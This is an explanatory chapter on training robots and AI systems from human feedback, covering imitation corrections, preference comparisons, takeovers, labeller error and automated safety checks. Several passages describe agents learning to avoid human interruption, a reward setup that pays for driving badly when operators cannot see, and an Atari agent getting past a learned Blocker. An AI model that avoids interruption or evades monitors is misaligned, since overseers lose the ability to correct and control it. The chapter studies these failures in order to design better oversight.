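The 2016 robot study is an early result from ten people and one small network, and later work supports only part of it. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, a 2026 paper, a program supplied all the labels. Training on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs gave 66.7 percent success, while training on the same number of labels for states the learner had reached gave 87.8 percent. Using more than four times as many labels from the teacher's own runs raised success to only 78.8 percent. A modern network can evidently learn recoveries in clutter when the labels are good, so human labelling is a likelier cause of the problem in the 2016 study than the difficulty of the states.

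In *VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot hand attempted three tasks without supervision, and a person corrected its failures. After a failure, the software picked the three moments when the policy was least certain, and the person watched a two-second clip of each. The person chose the moment that most needed correcting, and the simulator restarted there. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, they then finished the task by moving the robot's hand with their own, and saw the effect of everything they did.

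| Task | Success after 150 demonstrations | Success after 50 demonstrations and 100 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pan on a burner | 50% | 72% |
| The same, from harder starting positions | 30% | 36% |
| Open a drawer | 93% | 97% |
| The same, from harder starting positions | 79% | 86% |
| Turn a valve | 98% | 97% |
| The same, from harder starting positions | 84% | 92% |

So people can teach recoveries well when they perform the recoveries themselves. Each correction took at most 2.3 seconds longer than a demonstration, and about 40 percent less time than when the person had to watch the whole failed run. However, this method requires rewinding the run, which an engineer can do in a simulator but not on a real street.

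A different problem arises when the labeller sees more than the robot did. *VLX-Go* (2026) describes a robot that learns to follow a person, using labels from a program that knows everyone's true position. Some labels were to speed up when nothing visible to the robot's camera justified it, and training on them sharply increased collisions. The researchers had to filter the labels, keeping, for instance, those in which the robot was too close and should back off. A human labeller who has watched a recording to the end could make the same mistake. If they know that a child will step out from behind a van, they may mark "brake" two seconds before the child is visible, and the policy can't learn when to brake from images that show only a van.

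### Comparing two results

Choosing the better of two results takes judgement but no skill at the controls. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such choices to teach simulated robots movements that nobody could have demonstrated with a joystick. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. They could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare.

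A model then has to turn these choices into a score. It assigns a predicted reward to every step, and the rewards in a clip add up to a total R. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is taken to be

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Equal totals give 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the policy learns by *reinforcement learning*, trial and error aimed at raising a numerical reward, and its new behaviour supplies more clips to compare. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, so the model never assigns a choice a probability above 95 percent.

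A method trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. People typically made each comparison in three to five seconds. They gave comparisons more consistently than scores, which was the main reason for using comparisons.

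The method also failed in the game Qbert, where the policy never learned to pass the first level from human comparisons, perhaps because such short clips were confusing. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The early clips hadn't covered what a better player would do, so people had to keep comparing clips as the policy changed. DAgger repeatedly collects new labels from the expert for the same reason.

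Developers later applied the method to language models, asking people to compare two replies to a request instead of two clips. A person who couldn't write a good explanation of a tax rule may still recognise the better of two. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the dominant way to align large language models. The standard form of this method still fits a reward model to pairwise choices with the formula above.

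Waymo has used a similar method for driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how raters found the moment in a recording when a rare event, such as a scooter falling over, first became visible. A model proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software cut these to about a dozen varied ones. The raters picked three and scored them out of 10, without having to specify a steering angle. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

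The scores also show a weakness of copying recorded driving. One driving model was among the closest to the path the recorded car had taken, yet it ranked below most of its rivals on the raters' scores. Several paths can be acceptable in an emergency, and a path slightly off the recorded one may be much worse than a completely different one. But the raters judged each path against the recorded movements of other road users, who couldn't react to it, so the labels still depend partly on what the raters imagined would happen.

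### Praise that depends on the learner

Another difficulty with scores and praise is that their meaning shifts as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The dog followed a script. For two rounds it behaved badly, tolerably or well, depending on the worker's group, and in the third round it took the same tolerable detour for everyone. Workers rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The first step of the detour averaged 9.8 among workers who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen a tolerable one and −10.8 among those who had seen a good one.

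The workers were apparently rating improvement. The matching quantity in reinforcement learning is the *advantage*, which is an action's value minus the current policy's average value in that state. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 9. If the learner usually picks the first, the action worth 5 has an advantage of about 3. Once the learner usually picks the last, the same action has an advantage of about −4.

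MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the robot's current behaviour. One of them used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. An older method that treats feedback as a fixed score learned only three. Praise could even make the older method unlearn a behaviour. After a rapid burst of rewards had taught the robot to stay still, a single, milder reward lowered its estimate of the value of staying. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that COACH can also settle on poor behaviour, and proved that a modified version converges.

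This means that a stored label of "good", given to a clumsy robot in March, may be wrong for training a competent one in June. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) found such drift in the scores that 50 people gave to learning agents in three games, with near-identical behaviour getting very different scores at different times. Its method compares only scores given within the same five seconds, which mostly cancels out slow changes in standards. This worked better than learning from the raw scores when the evaluators were the 15 who had done best on cognitive tests. With all 50, it did slightly worse than the raw scores in one game. Training a separate model of each person and combining the models' votes worked best in every game.

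How people correct a robot by hand also depends on how competent it is. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in holes. When the arm would have succeeded in a quarter of its attempts, people failed to correct 11 percent of the errors and needlessly corrected 2 percent of the successes. When it would have succeeded in three quarters, they missed 3 percent of the errors but corrected 10 percent of the successes. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard. Even the better arm would have failed a quarter of the time, so the study provides little evidence about boredom with a machine that almost never fails. The result does make the lack of a correction a doubtful label, because it can mean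 either approval or low expectations.

### Mistakes that labellers share

If each labeller is wrong 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of five labellers is wrong 16 percent of the time, and a vote of 25 is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. If everyone is instead wrong on the same 30 percent of cases, the majority is wrong 30 percent of the time, however many labellers vote.

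People can make this kind of shared error when they judge by appearances. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which can hide factual mistakes. Training a policy on such judgements rewards longer answers with more citations.

Wu tested how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty online workers compared pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices, but in 200 cases the page showed them the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers missed the swap 91 percent of the time, and many praised the reply they had rejected. Asking labellers for reasons is therefore a poor check on their choices, though this doesn't prove that the original choices were wrong. The workers also agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56 percent of the time, when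 guessing would give 50 percent, which is a more direct warning about the labels.

Wu also swapped labels on purpose before training two reward models. Swapping 16 percent of them halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies in the smaller model, and halving the gap in the larger model took 33 percent. Swapping 10 percent lowered accuracy on ordinary tests by less than one point, so those tests barely showed the damage. Errors concentrated in the closest pairs did far more harm than the same number of errors in clear pairs, and people are presumably least sure about close pairs.

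Experts don't necessarily give better labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental health experts rating AI responses disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On how well a response kept professional boundaries, their agreement was 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a label mostly reflected who had given it. Averaging the ratings doesn't solve this, because if half the experts want a direct question about suicide and half want a gentler approach, the average may describe a response none of them would give.

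### Results beyond the labeller's competence

For long or difficult work, there may be nobody who knows the right answer. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science read records of software agents failing a task and marked the step they thought caused the failure. Two students who read the same record picked the same step 40 percent of the time, and in 38 percent of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. An engineer who trained an agent on one student's answer would often penalise a step that another student thought harmless.

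People label even long recordings consistently when they have something visible to look for. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), three people marked the moments at which a robot gave up on an attempt and tried again. Their marks differed by 0.19 seconds on average, and each recording took them less than a minute to label. Simpler questions also save time. In a test reported by *ARM* (2026), five people labelled two and a half times as many samples per shift when they marked only whether the robot was making progress, losing it or doing neither, instead of finding the exact boundaries between stages of the task.

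An AI assistant can make the first judgements, but the people who check them must be able to recognise its mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge of teaching videos whose output researchers had seeded with errors. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct judgements. At these rates, if the judge were wrong one time in ten, about two thirds of the experts' objections would be mistaken.

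*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger grows when people train AI systems to do research that people can barely evaluate. Systematic flaws in the supervision then produce systematic errors in the research, which human reviewers are unlikely to catch because they share those flaws. The argument is theoretical, but the same reasoning applies to a delivery robot. If every labeller mistakes black ice for wet tarmac on camera, the policy will learn to drive over it, and the same labellers will approve the recordings.

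### Matching the label to the task

Demonstrations suit skills that depend on quick, continuous correction, such as steering through a crowd or pushing an object out of a cluster, provided a person can do the task. If the policy also needs to learn recoveries, a person can demonstrate them from the point of failure, ideally in a simulator.

Action labels work best when there are few choices and their effects are easy to foresee. At the blocked pavement, a labeller can choose sensibly between waiting, turning back and using the road, but would struggle to give the wheel angle for rolling down the kerb. The labeller should see only what the robot could have seen at that moment, at least until they answer. Fine-grained action labels make more sense when a program can compute them. Policies trained on human corrections can also supply them, as in *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), where later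 policies relabel the robot's earlier runs.

Comparisons suit behaviour that people can recognise but not perform, or that has several good versions, such as how much room to leave when passing a pedestrian. The clips need to be long enough to show the consequences. After watching two-second clips, people might prefer a robot that moves off briskly to one that waits, when five more seconds would have shown the first robot meeting a car.

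## Using takeovers as training data

An operator who takes over just before a failure demonstrates a recovery in much the same way as one who restarts a simulator at that point, but can do so on a real street, where events can't be replayed. The operator controls the robot for a few seconds, sees the effect of every movement, and hands control back. If the robot records those seconds, the takeover also provides labels for states in which the policy was going wrong.

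### Recording only the rescue

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) starts from the problem that experts struggle to label actions for DAgger when they can't see the effect of their labels. Letting the expert control a share of the steps doesn't solve this. If control switches between driver and policy from one step to the next, the car responds to the driver only some of the time. Drivers feel this as lag, which tends to make them overcorrect.

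In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives the car until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The expert then takes control, steers back to safety and returns control with a button. The engineers add only the expert's driving to the training data and retrain the policy after each round.

Each policy had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. It learned first from 10,000 recorded steps and then from up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the real-car trials, the obstacles existed only in simulation. One driver could see them and used a second set of controls, while a safety driver watched the actual road. Over roughly a kilometre of driving per method, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one simulated collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one simulated collision, and HG-DAgger's did neither. These counts are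 too small to prove much, and Kelly and colleagues treat them as a reason for more testing. In simulation, where testing was easier, HG-DAgger also learned faster, and DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy had a larger share of control. That fits the explanation about lag, although nobody tested it directly.

The takeovers also provided a rough measure of danger. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the system recorded how much they disagreed each time the expert stepped in. The average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers became a threshold. In simulation, runs that started in states above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it.

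HG-DAgger still needs an expert who watches constantly and reacts quickly. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people can't do that, which rules out much monotonous monitoring of the kind that failed at Tempe.

### Letting the robot request help

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to request a takeover, so the person can do something else until then. It requests help in states that are *novel* or *risky*. A state counts as novel if several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, choose very different actions there. It counts as risky if a separate network, trained on earlier runs, predicts that the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there. A familiar state can also be risky, since a robot may still get stuck in a narrow gap it has encountered many times.

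The person chooses a budget, which sets the thresholds for novelty and risk. With a budget of 1 percent, the robot requests help when a state would rank in the top 1 percent of those it has visited by either measure. In one experiment with that budget, the robot requested help for novelty at 1.15 percent of steps and for risk at 0.79 percent. The standard for returning control to the robot is stricter, because with a single threshold control could pass back and forth every few steps. The risk must be below the median, and the robot's chosen action must be close to the person's.

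Because the thresholds are relative, the requests won't stop just because the robot improves. Even a very good robot has a worst 1 percent of states, so someone has to lower the budget to reduce them. Hoque and colleagues suggest a higher budget in training than in service, and perhaps a lower one at night when few operators are available.

One experiment compared training methods on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All the policies started from 30 demonstrations, and the behaviour cloning policy received extra recordings to make up for its lack of takeover data.

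| Method | Takeovers per successful training run | Human actions per successful training run | Successes in 100 unaided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | None | 24 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger gave the best policy, but its operator also performed more than twice as many actions per run as HG-DAgger's, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

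burden = number of takeovers × (L + actions per takeover)

where L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, counted in steps. With the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if L exceeds about 38 steps. That is plausible for someone who has to put down other work and make sense of an unfamiliar scene. The formula also leaves out the continuous watching that HG-DAgger requires.

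Ten people each looked after three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, which has robots request help, and 5.1 when people watched all three and chose when to step in. With ThriftyDAgger, people performed slightly fewer actions and had time to play a card-matching game between requests.

### What the robot did before the takeover

HG-DAgger learns only from the operator's actions, but the rest of the recording also has some value. The robot's last actions before a takeover were probably faulty, since something made the operator step in. Its actions during the much longer stretches without a takeover were perhaps acceptable, although the operator may have been looking elsewhere or have decided that a clumsy movement wasn't worth correcting.

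*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Sirius that uses all of these parts but gives them different weights. It raises the operator's corrections to half of the training data and keeps the original demonstrations at their natural share. It gives zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, because the robot performed about that many in the roughly two seconds the operator took to react. Unchallenged robot actions fill the rest. Each example's weight is its class's new share of the data divided by its old share. Suppose corrections make up 5 percent of the steps, demonstrations 30 percent and unchallenged actions 60 percent. Each correction then counts ten times as much (50/5), and each unchallenged action counts a third as much (20/60).

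Sirius ran on a real robot arm that inserted gears into a board and packed coffee pods into a drawer. Each task started with 30 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of supervised work. A round ended when the operator's corrections totaled a third as many steps as the demonstrations, so after three rounds the human had operated the arm for twice as many steps as in the demonstrations alone. Liu and colleagues report a success rate 27 percent higher than the best earlier methods on the real arm and 8 percent higher in simulation. Success rates fell when they removed the special weight from any one class. When storage was limited, discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked as well as keeping everything, even in one task where this left only 15 percent of the data.

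With Sirius, the share of steps that needed a person fell from round to round. A later system, *ARMADA* (2025), cut that share by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA's share started higher. The share can also fall because an operator grows more tolerant, and Sirius had only one operator per experiment.

Giving faulty actions a weight of zero keeps the policy from copying them, but doesn't teach it to avoid them. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses takeovers as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. The action just before a takeover scores −1 and every other action scores 0, so the policy is trained to cause as few takeovers as possible. Reinforcement learning also passes the penalty back to the earlier actions that led to the takeover, shrinking it a little at each step. If each step multiplies the penalty by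 0.99, an action that makes a takeover inevitable 15 steps later is worth about −0.86.

The paper illustrates the advantage with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes too, whereas one trained to avoid the takeover may learn to slow down earlier, so nobody has to brake hard.

| Part of the recording | HG-DAgger | Sirius | RLIF |
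|---|---|---|---|
| Unchallenged robot actions | Discards them | Copies them at reduced weight | Scores them 0 |
| Robot actions just before a takeover | Discards them | Gives the last 15 no weight | Scores the last one −1 |
| The operator's actions | Copies them | Copies them at high weight | Uses them as experience, good or bad |

RLIF can learn from an operator who drives badly, provided the operator knows when the robot is in trouble. In simulation, one expert made a two-legged figure walk only about 20 percent as well as a good policy. On a scale where the good policy scores 100, HG-DAgger scored 12 after learning from this expert and RLIF scored 103. When the same expert intervened at random moments, RLIF scored only 19. The simulated expert normally decided when to intervene using a value function that could be far better than its own actions, and RLIF did worse as that function became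 less accurate. On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95 percent of attempts.

### Adding the robot's own successes

Reinforcement learning can also use a separate measure of success, so the robot learns from its own attempts as well as from the operator. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A classifier uses camera images to detect when the task is complete, then gives a reward. While the robot practises, a person can take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in three dimensions. Each training batch draws half its data from the demonstrations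 and half from the robot's practice.

A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value of each action from the reward and the value of what comes next. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimated values. An awkward correction can therefore still be useful. It shows the robot one way to recover, and the robot can replace it with a quicker one found in later practice.

The tasks included flipping an object in a pan, assembling parts of a computer motherboard, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Most policies succeeded almost every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. Their success rate was about double that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and they finished 1.8 times as fast. The robot had to practise under supervision for those hours, and each task needed its own success classifier. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) still used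 HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL as baselines for a new method, on five tasks with a real arm.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a related idea to a general-purpose robot model in *π∗0.6* (2025). The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. RECAP, its training method, fits a value function to demonstrations and robot runs, then uses it to estimate each action's advantage over the robot's usual behaviour. RECAP marks an action "good" if its advantage is above a threshold. The model trains on all the runs, including failed ones, and learns to associate each action with its marker. At run time, engineers set the marker to "good". According to *ExToken* (2026), this lets RECAP learn from flawed runs by supervised training, without the less stable policy-gradient methods of reinforcement learning.

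RECAP marks every human correction as good, so it relies on the operator's actions being right, whereas RLIF uses only the timing of the takeover. Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train π∗0.6 to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

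### Replacing most of the operating

All these methods still need someone to operate the robot for the demonstrations and corrections. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave most of that work to an *assistant expert*, a program built from one human demonstration. The person marks which parts of the demonstration need precision, such as the last few centimetres before a grasp. In a new scene, vision software finds the object, and the program shifts the recorded path to match.

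The assistant then collects the remaining demonstrations and takes turns with the policy during practice. The policy never acts in the parts of the task that require precision, where its early mistakes would cause most of the failures. A person watches and steps in only when the task is about to fail, for example when the assistant grasps a cup at a bad angle.

Across two simulated and two real tasks, people performed nine to ten times fewer actions than with HG-DAgger or Sirius. Average success rates were within four percent of those methods' rates. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the workload of the simulated basketball task at 25 instead of 57, and that of a real task with a toy duck and a cooker at 38 instead of 82. Only ten people took part in the simulations and five in the real tasks.

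With 30 demonstrations, the trained policy was slightly worse than the assistant that had taught it, so an engineer could have used the assistant directly. With 80, the policy succeeded in 97.8 percent of basketball attempts, compared with 91.7 percent for the assistant. The method lets a person operate the system less, but they must still notice when both the policy and its assistant are about to fail. The task must also have a path that a program can shift from one place to another, so the method suits handling a cup on a table better than moving along a crowded pavement.

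### Takeovers that come too early or too late

A takeover can prevent a failure and still produce poor training data. If the operator steps in early, much of the recording shows things the robot can already do. If they step in late, the recording begins with the operator trying to undo the mistake, and the training data may never include an example of avoiding it.

In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the timing of takeovers affects the retrained policy. Their simulated robot had to open a drawer and then grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. They compared six fixed takeover times, keeping the number of expert actions in the training data the same. The retrained policy succeeded 42 percent of the time with immediate takeovers and 78 percent with takeovers at step 80.

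Their method adjusts the moment of the request. It compares signals inside the robot's model with signals from successful runs, and requests help when the difference exceeds a threshold. It then checks the expert's first few actions. If the expert starts by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the threshold goes down. If the policy would have done nearly the same as the expert, the request probably came too early, so the threshold goes up. The update is

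new threshold = old threshold × exp(−βy)

where y is 1 for a late takeover, −1 for an early one and 0 if the evidence is unclear. With β = 0.1, one late takeover lowers the threshold by about 10 percent.

TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. In 12 of the 15, a rule that took over only after a failure did worse than recording complete demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues used that rule in place of a human watcher and a program in place of the expert, so the simulations show that late takeovers do harm, but not how late real people would be. TimelyDAgger also did best on a real robot that had to plug in a cable, but those results come from selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials, which are weaker evidence than a complete record.

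On a public road, the most useful moment to take over for training may come later than the safest one. A safety driver can't let the car continue towards a pedestrian to get a more useful recording, and taking over can itself cause harm. Engineers would have to look for the most useful moment in simulation or on low-risk parts of the task.

### Silence read as consent

Most of a robot's experience contains no takeover. *Old Experience, New Lessons* tested copying all of that experience in simulation, using a teacher that always knew the best action. The teacher stepped in only when the robot's action differed from its own by more than a set amount, and it checked less often as training progressed. An action that the teacher didn't correct could therefore be slightly wrong or unchecked.

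The table gives success rates when each method collected its own data. The last column is the paper's own method, SeRA.

| Task | Human corrections only | Adding all unchallenged actions | Adding them with Sirius's weights | SeRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 57.9% | 41.2% | 34.8% | 79.8% |
| Pick up a can | 97.9% | 84.0% | 87.1% | 99.8% |
| Fit a square nut | 91.7% | 69.5% | 77.4% | 96.2% |
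| Lift with two arms | 96.7% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Assemble three pieces | 94.0% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 98.4% |

Copying the robot's own actions lowered success on all five tasks, even with weights that removed the actions just before a takeover. A third variant, which copied robot actions only from successful runs, did worse than corrections alone on four of the five. Copying did help with the two-arm lift when all the methods trained on the same fixed data. The absence of a takeover is therefore sometimes useful evidence, but it isn't reliable enough to treat every action the operator allowed as a label.

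SeRA keeps the old camera images but replaces the old actions. It reruns each old situation through later versions of the policy, which have learned from more corrections. It uses the latest version's action only if at least ten later versions are available and they largely agree. Because these versions may all share a mistake, the policy can learn any action that is no further from the new action than the old one was. If the robot originally turned by 2 degrees and the later versions choose 10, any turn from 2 to 18 degrees is acceptable. Training on many similar scenes then narrows the range.

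Without these two precautions, a policy that relabels its own past can train on its own errors. On three-piece assembly with fixed data, SeRA succeeded 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent without the agreement check and 36.3 percent with nearly exact targets.

On a real robot that picked two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl, SeRA succeeded in 80 percent of 20 trials. A method that learned from the same human feedback, but not from the robot's own experience, succeeded in 40 percent. The training data included about 20 minutes of demonstrations and just under 10 minutes of corrections, and each method trained for 14 hours on one graphics processor. The 40 percent method discarded short fragments of human correction at the edges of takeovers. Keeping those fragments, without any relabelling, raised success to 60 percent, which is half of the improvement. With only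 20 trials per method, the difference between 80 and 40 percent is unlikely to be luck, but the difference between 80 and 60 percent easily could be.

### Relying on rescue

With a good operator, a robot can succeed much more often than its policy would alone. In ThriftyDAgger's ring task, the policy trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in all 20 tests when a person could step in, but in only 57 of 100 on its own. A company that judged its delivery robots by completed deliveries would be measuring the robots and operators together, and might remove the operators too soon.

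The learning method can make the same error. If an operator rescues every failing run, every run ends in success, and a method that credits all the actions in a successful run will also credit the robot's mistakes, such as heading for the kerb. Liu and colleagues ran into a form of this problem with Sirius. Their human and robot together completed every task, so the recordings contained no failures. A standard reinforcement learning method trained on them struggled to learn which actions were valuable, even with extra rewards that marked the takeovers. Engineers can reduce the problem by recording who was in control at each step and by regularly testing the policy without help in settings where a failure would do no damage.

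### Learning to avoid interruption

A learner can also come to avoid takeovers in ways the operator never intended. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, as it often does, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted it to give up the more valuable job.

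Suppose sorting indoors is worth 0.6, fetching a box is worth 1, and a person interrupts half of the trips, which are then worth nothing. A learner that averages what actually happened after it went outside gets 0.5, so it prefers to stay in. This is how *Sarsa* learns, a standard method that updates the value of an action with

reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

where γ discounts the future. The interruption changes the next action, so it changes the learned value. *Q-learning* instead uses

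reward + γ × value of the best next action

The best action outside is to fetch the box, whether or not the person allowed it on that trip. Q-learning therefore assigns the trip a value of about 1, and the agent keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if it ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa can get it with a small change, using the action the policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed. They also showed that an idealised learner for any computable, deterministic environment can have it. The interruption must replace the robot's choice with another action, as if the robot had chosen that action itself. If a person picks the robot up and carries it, the robot may treat this as part of its environment and learn to avoid it. The robot must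 also make enough uninterrupted trips to learn what fetching a box is worth.

HIL-SERL's critic resembles the modified Sarsa because it estimates the next state's value from what the policy would do there rather than what the operator did. The proof covers small problems where values are stored in a table and experience is unlimited, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a neural network after two hours of practice.

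RLIF has no such protection, because avoiding takeovers is its whole objective. This works well when the only way to avoid a takeover is to do the task properly. But on streets where the video link often drops, the operator can't see a delivery robot driving badly, so a robot trained this way would get the same reward as for driving safely. Changing the update rule wouldn't help, because the reward depends on whether someone interrupts.

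Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. Because the warehouse robot doesn't learn from interruptions, it will go out whenever it rains, and someone will have to bring it in each time. If its owners want it to learn about rain, they have to teach it separately, by labeling the rainy trips or lowering the reward for getting wet.

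## Replacing human approval with a trained check

An operator's interventions can train both the robot's policy and a second model that intervenes in the operator's place. Once the second model is trained, the operator can stop watching. The policy can still choose dangerous actions, as long as the second model blocks them.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). They wanted a reinforcement learning agent to learn without making a single serious mistake, even at the beginning, when it acts more or less at random. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do that, because the agent learns that an action is bad only by trying it.

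### Learning when to block

The method has three steps:

1. A new agent starts playing while the game runs slowly. For about four and a half hours, a person sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it, the game receives a safe action instead, and the agent gets a penalty.
2. The system stores each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it. An image classifier called the Blocker learns from these labels to reproduce the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold so that it would rather block too much than too little.
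3. The person leaves, and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with the Blocker in the person's place.

Because losing an Atari game harms nobody, Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. They picked outcomes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
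|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. An agent that was penalised but not blocked after the person left never quite stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what to avoid. As it went on learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had never seen, including one that earlier training had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

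The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner because the agent could score more by getting past it. If the agent died at the right moment, it could replay the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker worked for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike anything in the labeled data, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

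Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Two of the researchers had labelled the frames, and they had made these mistakes even though they had defined the catastrophe and knew exactly what to look for.

### The price of rare examples

The person's time in the first step is roughly

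time = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little under four and a half hours.

The value of ρ was low because an untrained agent constantly enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that good from the start, labelling would have taken 110 days round the clock, even though the rule being taught fits in one sentence. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that labelling would take at least a year.

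Training a check takes more human time when the agent behaves well, because the person has to watch more safe behaviour for each bad example. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early on, possibly in simulation, and calling the person only when the agent nears unfamiliar or dangerous states. Their method also requires a task slow enough for a person to block an action before it happens.

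### A check made of written rules

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, are slow enough for a person to approve each action. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval. In *auto mode*, an automated check makes the decision instead. Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

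Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions go to the check. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so they skip it, as do actions the user has allowed by a narrow standing rule. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because developers can review and undo them later. Everything else goes to the check, including most commands and any change outside the project.

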